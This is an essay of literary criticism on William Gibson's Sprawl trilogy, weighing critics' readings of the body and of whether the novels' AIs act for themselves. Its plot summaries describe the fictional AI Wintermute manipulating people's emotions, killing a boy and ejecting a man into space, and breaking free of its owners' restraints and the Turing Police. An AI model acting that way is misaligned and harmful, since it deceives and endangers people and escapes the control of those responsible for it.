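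In *Count Zero*, Csicsery-Ronay writes, "Only Virek hates 'the meat.'" Josef Virek, the novel's villain, is an enormously rich man whose diseased body survives in a vat outside Stockholm. He receives visitors in a simulated Barcelona and hopes to move into cyberspace for good. A similar wish drove the hero of Gibson's first novel. The other characters in *Count Zero* don't share it, and for them bodiless exultation comes "suspiciously close to murder". The young hacker Bobby, for example, nearly dies on his first run.

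"Hates" is probably the wrong word for Virek, though. Csicsery-Ronay notes that Virek urges Marly, the disgraced gallery owner he has hired, to live hourly in her own flesh, which sounds like envy from a man who no longer can. If it is envy, hardly anyone in *Count Zero* feels the hackers' pure contempt for the body, and the reversal goes further than Csicsery-Ronay claimed.

Csicsery-Ronay still thinks the correction fails, because Gibson can't make a humane and compassionate story as pleasurable as the bodiless thrills of *Neuromancer*. He concludes that the book makes one think "more fondly of the sin than of the atonement". Turner is so remote that he seems to have switched off his own feelings. The chases and weapons are as exciting as ever, while everything Gibson sets against them, including a mechanical artist and a group of voodoo spirits, slows the story down. In the first novel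 ecstasy and grief were almost fused, so when Gibson cut out the ecstasy he lost the grief as well. Turner ends up with a wife and child at his family's old country place, but his late brother had made it into a hidden fortress, and Csicsery-Ronay doesn't trust the idyll.

Many readers would agree that *Count Zero* is the less exciting novel, but this means only that Gibson couldn't make life in the body as thrilling as escape from it. If the essay is right that he was doing penance, he presumably thought he had done something wrong, which is evidence against the claim that he endorsed the escape. The motive is partly a guess, though. In the interview with McCaffery, Gibson explained that he wanted to slow down and learn how to do characters.

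### Bodies the critics overlooked

Some critics find only contempt for the body in the novels. Tarapata's *Beyond Disability*, a disability studies thesis on Gibson, quotes McCarron's statement that cyberpunk writers' interest in the body is "of strictly negative kind" and that pure mind is the goal of the genre. It also quotes Sherryl Vint's *Bodies of Tomorrow*, which calls cyberspace "the consummate world of the Cartesian dualist", someone who, like Descartes, believes that the mind and the body are separate. Tarapata disagrees with both. She thinks critics were so taken with cyberspace that they ignored the characters, few of whom have bodies that people would call normal, and that no other genre captures the material reality of physical disability as well as cyberpunk does.

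Tarapata has a good case against McCarron, but Vint looks more like an ally. Tarapata rejects Vint's statement that *Neuromancer* is about the "consequences of forgetting that we are embodied human beings", but a novel about those consequences is unlikely to be encouraging readers to forget their bodies. Vint's chapter on cyberpunk is subtitled "Return of the Repressed Body". She says that cyberspace appeals to people because it represses the body, but she can say this without thinking that Gibson shares the attraction. On *When Cyber Was Punk*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she gives *Neuromancer* "more of a pass" than later, more macho cyberpunk, because Case is small and pale and not much good at anything physical.

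Bodies are present from the start. Uncanny Magazine's *The Future in the Flesh* points to the opening scene, in which a bartender with a jerking prosthetic arm and steel in his teeth serves a crowd of addicts. Dani Cavallaro, whom Tarapata also quotes, suggests that body and technology are so close in cyberpunk because its writers had watched the arrival of technologies that earlier authors could only imagine. People wore many of these technologies. Bruce Sterling's examples, which Suvin reproduces, include the Walkman and the soft contact lens, and he says that the technology of the eighties "sticks to the skin".

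Thomas Foster discusses the question in "Meat Puppets or Robopaths", a chapter of *The Souls of Cyberfolk* (2005). "Meat puppet" is the novel's name for Molly's old job, which may be the book's best argument against the hackers' contempt for the body. She paid for her implants by working as a prostitute with a device that cut off her senses. As Gibson explained to Leary, her mind was absent while a program ran her muscles. Then the device began to fail, and she remembered what the customers had done.

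Molly's mind and body are separated more completely than those of any other living character in *Neuromancer*, and there is no exultation in it. Her mind was out of the way so that other people could use her body. Case is free to call his body meat because nobody is renting it. Critics who base their account of the novel on Case and Dixie miss this. It is hard to believe that a writer who simply shared the hackers' contempt would have given Molly that history.

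### The end of the trilogy and after

The ending of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* is harder to defend. Bobby and Angie, lovers since the end of *Count Zero*, leave their bodies to die and live on together inside a memory device, and Gibson does seem to reward their escape. Suvin calls the ending "tired old stuff" and thinks it completes a decline from a critical use of cyberspace to an escapist one. He compares it with Fritz Lang's silent film *Der müde Tod* (1921), in which two defeated lovers also pass into another world together, except that Lang admits that the place belongs to Death. The comparison is unkind but accurate about Bobby and Angie's fate. This ending is the trilogy's strongest support for the view that Gibson came to approve of leaving the body, and critics who rely on the beach scene need to account for it.

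Gibson soon moved away from that ending. Critics call his next three solo novels, *Virtual Light*, *Idoru* and *All Tomorrow's Parties* (1993–1999), the Bridge novels, after the squatters' town on San Francisco's ruined Bay Bridge. Neil Easterbrook finds in them "a return to human corporeality and agency", and Suoranta starts from that judgment in *The Ironic Transhumanity of William Gibson's The Peripheral*. A bicycle messenger, whose job is physical, replaces the console cowboy. Laney, a data analyst, becomes so immersed in his data that it kills him. Rei Toei, a simulated Japanese pop star, wants a physical body and gets one from a machine in a convenience store. Wiggins, in a thesis on cyberpunk's later history, writes that existence as information has become "the new prison", which reverses Case's complaint about his flesh.

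Calling this a "return" is slightly misleading, because it implies that Gibson had stopped valuing the body. Collins finds that he already treats the material body as valuable in the stories of *Burning Chrome*, most of which are older than *Neuromancer*, and Case had learned something similar on the beach. Rei Toei's wish is new, however, since Dixie Flatline knew what he had lost but asked only to be erased.

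## Do Gibson's machines act for themselves?

Rei Toei can want a body only if a machine can want things, and critics have never agreed on whether the machines of the Sprawl novels do. Wintermute behaves as though it wants something. It spends years preparing the break-in. It persuades an eight-year-old boy to leave a key where the crew will need it, then kills him so that nobody will find it. When Armitage's mind gives way and the old Colonel Corto comes back, Wintermute ejects him into space. It also manipulates people's feelings. Peter Riviera, the crew's illusionist, conjures up Molly's body piece by piece in a cabaret act, and Molly suspects that Wintermute arranged it so that she would hate him enough to finish the job.

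Yet Wintermute can't explain why it is doing any of this. It tells Case that it is under a compulsion, like a salmon swimming upstream, and that it has only "speculations" about the reason. It expects the union to end its separate existence and make it part of "something bigger". Neuromancer also expects to die, and doesn't want to. It boasts that it creates its own personality, while Wintermute has to borrow faces from other people's memories. It describes the copy of Linda Lee on the beach as its last line of defence.

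Case asks Dixie Flatline about the motives of the AI Wintermute. Dixie says that he feels sentient himself but is just stored memory, and isn't likely to write anyone a poem. An AI might, he adds, but it "ain't no way human". He is also amused that Wintermute has Swiss citizenship while Tessier-Ashpool own its software and hardware. He compares this to owning a man's brain while the man's thoughts are Swiss. He can't see how anybody would tell a move by the company from a move the AI makes on its own. Critics have also had trouble telling what the AI does on its own from what its designer intended.

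### Marie-France's plan

The designer was Marie-France Tessier, 3Jane's mother, whose husband murdered her before she could finish her work. In *Cyberpunk*, Nixon (1992) argues that the two AIs unite "not because they have their own autonomous desires" but because Marie-France reconfigured them to do so and to destroy her husband's empire.

Nixon makes this claim in one sentence of her essay against cyberpunk's revolutionary pretensions. She thinks the cyberpunk writers borrowed from the feminist science fiction of the 1970s and then left it out of their history. Molly, with her blades, is a version of Jael, the assassin in Joanna Russ's *The Female Man*, without Jael's politics. Hackers in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* call the day the matrix changed "When It Changed", the title of a Russ story about men arriving in an all-female world. Nixon thinks Gibson reverses that story, so that women and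 female spirits take over a masculine space and male heroes have to win it back. The hacker jacks in, cuts through defensive software called ice, which she compares to a hymen, and proves his manhood by mastering the matrix and getting out alive.

Wintermute and Neuromancer, whom Nixon calls "quasi-masculine", fit this pattern if Marie-France is behind them, but not if they act for themselves. In this reading, she is a forerunner of Mamman Brigitte, the Vodou queen of the dead who inhabits the matrix in the later books. Nixon therefore attributes agency to a dead woman rather than to the machines.

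Nixon's general picture is persuasive, but some of the details are forced. Late in the essay she writes that the heroes prove their masculinity by their ability to "bore and inject". The phrase comes from a speech in which Dixie explains that their virus does not do this, because it approaches so slowly that the ice never detects it.

Nixon's evidence about Marie-France also has gaps. She quotes the AI Neuromancer's remark that Marie-France "prepared this road", but Neuromancer goes on to say that her husband choked her off before it could read "the book of her days". Nixon attributes a "sham immortality" to the husband's empire, but in the novel this is the family's frozen sleep, which Marie-France refused for herself. 3Jane remembers her mother's plan as a partnership in which the AIs would make the family's business decisions, yet the mind that emerges has no interest in the family. Nixon's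 best support comes near the end of the novel, where Case guesses that Marie-France "must have built" into Wintermute the compulsion to free itself and unite with its twin. Nobody in the novel offers a better explanation.

Even if Case is right, the desire could still be Wintermute's own. Every desire comes from somewhere, and a salmon has an urge to swim upstream even though evolution gave it that urge. Vaca (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (22)*, describes Wintermute as an AI that wants to break free from its restraining programming, and adds, "(don't we all?)". Wintermute's position is odder, because it wants to break free *because* of its programming, but the joke is a fair reply to Nixon.

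Case would do badly on her test. Wintermute's people ran a model of him that predicted he had about a month to live. They picked a man who would do anything to get back into the matrix, and had surgeons plant sacs of poison in his arteries that would dissolve unless he finished the job in time. The job is entirely someone else's idea. But Case wanted cyberspace long before Wintermute recruited him, and it would be strange to say that this desire stopped being his when Wintermute began to use it.

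Armitage is a better example of what Nixon has in mind. Molly says Wintermute built him "up from go", and she has noticed that he has no private life. He sits and stares at the wall until something clicks and he goes back to work. Armitage and Wintermute would be alike in this respect if a purpose that comes from a designer could never belong to whoever carries it out. But Wintermute has, by its own account, thought about its compulsion at enormous length, while Armitage shows no sign of thinking about his. Wintermute also decides how to proceed. It tells Case that it improvises more than it plans, and as far as anyone knows the murders were its own idea.

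Neuromancer is harder still for Nixon to explain, because it spends the novel trying to prevent the union that Marie-France supposedly designed both machines to seek. *Something Bigger*, a student essay on the two AIs, offers an ingenious theory that might help her: Marie-France divided the project to get round the Turing Police. On this theory, Wintermute has the drive but doesn't know its purpose, and Neuromancer understands itself but has no ambition, so neither machine is strictly trying to make itself smarter. This would explain why a designer might build in a compulsion and leave out the reason, but not why Neuromancer fights back. One could attribute its resistance to design too, but then design would explain anything the machines might have done, and Nixon's claim would no longer tell us much about them.

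She is right that Wintermute can't give the project up. It doesn't know what good the union will do and doesn't expect to exist afterwards, whereas people who die for a cause can usually say what the cause is. Wintermute has a great deal of freedom in how it pursues its goal, but apparently it can't abandon it. Case is somewhat freer to quit, since he could have stayed on the beach.

### People as parts of the machine

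Csicsery-Ronay also traces everything back to Marie-France, but he includes the human characters. In "The Sentimental Futurist", published the same year as Nixon's essay and summarised at the start of his own "Antimancer", he argued that every character in *Neuromancer* is an artist, a work of art or both, because they are all working parts of one evolving creation, Marie-France's unified AI. His title refers to the Italian Futurists, early twentieth-century artists who worshipped speed and machinery. He thinks Gibson writes about fusing with technology as ecstatically as they did, but with regret for the affections that people lose by it.

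"Antimancer" compares the plot to the growth of a body from its DNA. What happens to Molly, Case and Armitage is "ultimately" a readout of Marie-France's original program. The paper adds that they would have been "useless to Wintermute" if they had not lived at the very edge of their emotions, and it counts Molly's rage at Riviera's act as a vital part of Wintermute's plan. Once the two machines have united, the new mind has no more use for any of these characters, and the novel ends with a technology that "employs, but excludes, human beings".

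If this is right, Nixon can't deny agency to the machines while granting it to the men, because the hackers are carrying out the same program. The only person in the book who acts for herself has been dead for years. Nixon might not have minded much, since she calls Gibson's hackers hired guns and tools of the corporations. But then following someone else's design no longer sets Wintermute apart.

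"Readout" is too strong, though, because Marie-France can't have known about Case or Molly, and the plan nearly fails more than once. It depends on 3Jane, who gives up the password after Case shouts at her that if Wintermute wins, at least something will change. Wintermute had been whispering to 3Jane since she was a child, so her consent isn't entirely free, but she could have refused. Later in the same essay, Csicsery-Ronay more aptly calls Wintermute the novel's one significant reader, who has to interpret the text that Marie-France wrote and make it come true. Because she died before finishing it, Wintermute has to work out much of it alone.

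In an interview that Csicsery-Ronay quotes, the novelist Samuel R. Delany says that Wintermute "stands for a multinational corporation". He is discussing the Rastafarians of the orbital colony Zion, who can't tell Wintermute's imitation of their dub music from the real thing, and who then help Case as it wishes. The comparison is useful because people readily say that a company has aims, even though its founders set its purpose and its employees do all the work. But Delany's reading doesn't fit the plot, because Wintermute is working against the corporation that owns it.

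### The machines after the union

By *Count Zero*, Marie-France's program has finished, and the machines now act without her. Csicsery-Ronay shows that the pieces of the broken mind correspond to the original pair, Wintermute and Neuromancer. The Vodou spirits take Wintermute's place. Like Wintermute, they recruit people and appear in familiar forms, but they depend more on humans and are more willing to help them. The Boxmaker takes Neuromancer's place, but it makes unique objects, whereas Neuromancer absorbed people and could copy them endlessly. Its work resembles that of the American artist Joseph Cornell, who arranged old things in glass-fronted boxes. The box that sends Marly on her search contains a bird's wing bone, three old circuit boards, a ball of baked clay, a scrap of lace and a piece of human wrist bone with a burnt instrument set into it.

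The spirits also reverse the usual relation between hacker and machine, because here the machines use people. In Vodou a god possesses a worshipper, whom believers call its horse. Lucas, one of the priests, tells Bobby to think of the priestess Jackie as a cyberspace console and the snake god Danbala as a program that slots into her. Nixon cites this speech to show that Gibson turns women into equipment, but she describes the hackers as the riders, while in Lucas's explanation the rider is Danbala. Her criticism of how Gibson treats women still holds, and Csicsery-Ronay makes a similar one.

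What the machines want is much less clear. John Christie raised this problem in "Of AIs and Others" (1992), and Csicsery-Ronay says his own argument owes much to it. Christie observes that Gibson never had to explain Wintermute's desires, because Marie-France's program compelled it to act as it did. Without the program, Gibson needs another way to make the machines intelligible. Christie identifies two, a language of the spirit and a language of art, and thinks both fail. The spirits make deals with people, and Christie asks, "But why? What have humans got to exchange with them?" The Boxmaker wants to express time and distance, and Christie can find no reason except that it "simply may have nothing better to do".

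This fits poorly with Nixon's argument. She treats the program as a reason to deny that Wintermute has desires, while for Christie it lets readers follow what Wintermute is doing. The machines with the best claim to be acting for themselves are therefore the ones whose behaviour makes the least sense. A defender of Gibson could reply that Dixie warned that an AI is in no way human, but that defence is slightly too convenient, because it would excuse any unexplained behaviour.

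Gibson does explain some of it. The spirits gave a corporate scientist, Christopher Mitchell, the secret of a new kind of computer chip, and in exchange he altered the brain of his daughter Angie so that they could speak through her. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive* Angie learns that the fragments of the great mind went looking for forms to take, and that "the paradigms of vodou proved most appropriate". They seem to have adopted the religion for much the same reason that Wintermute borrowed faces, because they needed something that people would talk to. Readers learn the terms of the deal, but Christie's "why" still has no good answer. By the third novel the machines have themselves appropriated the religion, which bears on a question that Csicsery-Ronay takes from Kathleen Biddick, about whether Gibson is expressing solidarity with a religion of the African diaspora or appropriating its powers.

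The Boxmaker says more about itself than Christie allows. It tells Marly that the other fragments send it new things but that it prefers the old ones, then adds that perhaps it does their bidding. It has a preference but wonders whether the choice is its own. Wintermute is similarly puzzled by its compulsion, though the Boxmaker is in no hurry and its work doesn't require anyone to die.

Lance Olsen, in a 1992 book on Gibson, called the boxes "fake art" because a machine makes them in imitation of Cornell and apparently feels next to nothing. Csicsery-Ronay replies that each box is unique, that the Boxmaker doesn't care what becomes of them, and that he sees no reason an artist must feel anything so long as the viewer does. The Surrealists, after all, accepted chance combinations of objects as art. If he is right, Dixie's poem would be a poor test of a machine's inner life, since an AI could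 write a good poem and feel nothing.

He does think the boxes are fake in another way, because Gibson made them up to illustrate a theory of what deeply moving art would be like, and Marly can only report that they move her. They are also less independent than she supposes. Virek believes they will lead him to immortality, and they avoid being part of his scheme only because one of the spirits kills him in time.

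### Passing, and having a self

Gibson's Turing Police take their name from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner could not tell its typed answers from a person's. He introduced the idea with a party game in which a man tries to pass for a woman. Tyler Stevens's "Sinister Fruitiness" (1996) connects *Neuromancer*, the test and sexuality, and the connection is plausible. An English court convicted Turing in 1952 over a sexual relationship with a man, which makes it rather bitterly ironic, whether or not Gibson intended it, that the police force named after him exists to prevent an illegal union.

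Wintermute can pass for human when it needs to, as the Rastafarians discover, but it hardly tries with Case. It tells him that it doesn't have much of what he would call a personality, and that the faces it wears aren't masks, which implies that there is no other face underneath. This is a strange admission for a successful impostor, and it suggests a limit to Turing's test, which could show whether Wintermute talks like a person but not whether its purposes are its own.

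The test also assumes a single machine, but in *Count Zero* it is hard to say how many minds live in the matrix. The Boxmaker speaks of the others both as parts of itself and as strangers who won't talk to it. "Networks" is a good word for them, and it appears in the title of Anna McFarlane's chapter "AI and Cyberpunk Networks" in *AI narratives* (2020), a history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines.

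Agrawal (2023) argues in *William Gibson's Sprawl Trilogy* that Gibson's AI struggles for a selfhood it can never fully attain, because its makers imposed human-centred limits on it. The argument fits Wintermute well for most of the first novel, when the AI can't know the password and has what Dixie calls a shotgun wired to its forehead. But it doesn't fit the ending, where the united mind escapes those limits, or the sequels, where no human causes its break-up.

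Agrawal is more sceptical about real machines, and argues that a computer could never write a poem like T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because art draws on lived experience. Gibson was less sure, as Dixie thinks an AI just might write a poem, and in *Count Zero* Marly watches the Boxmaker's arms finish what Gibson calls a "new poem". Like Eliot's, it is made largely of salvaged fragments.
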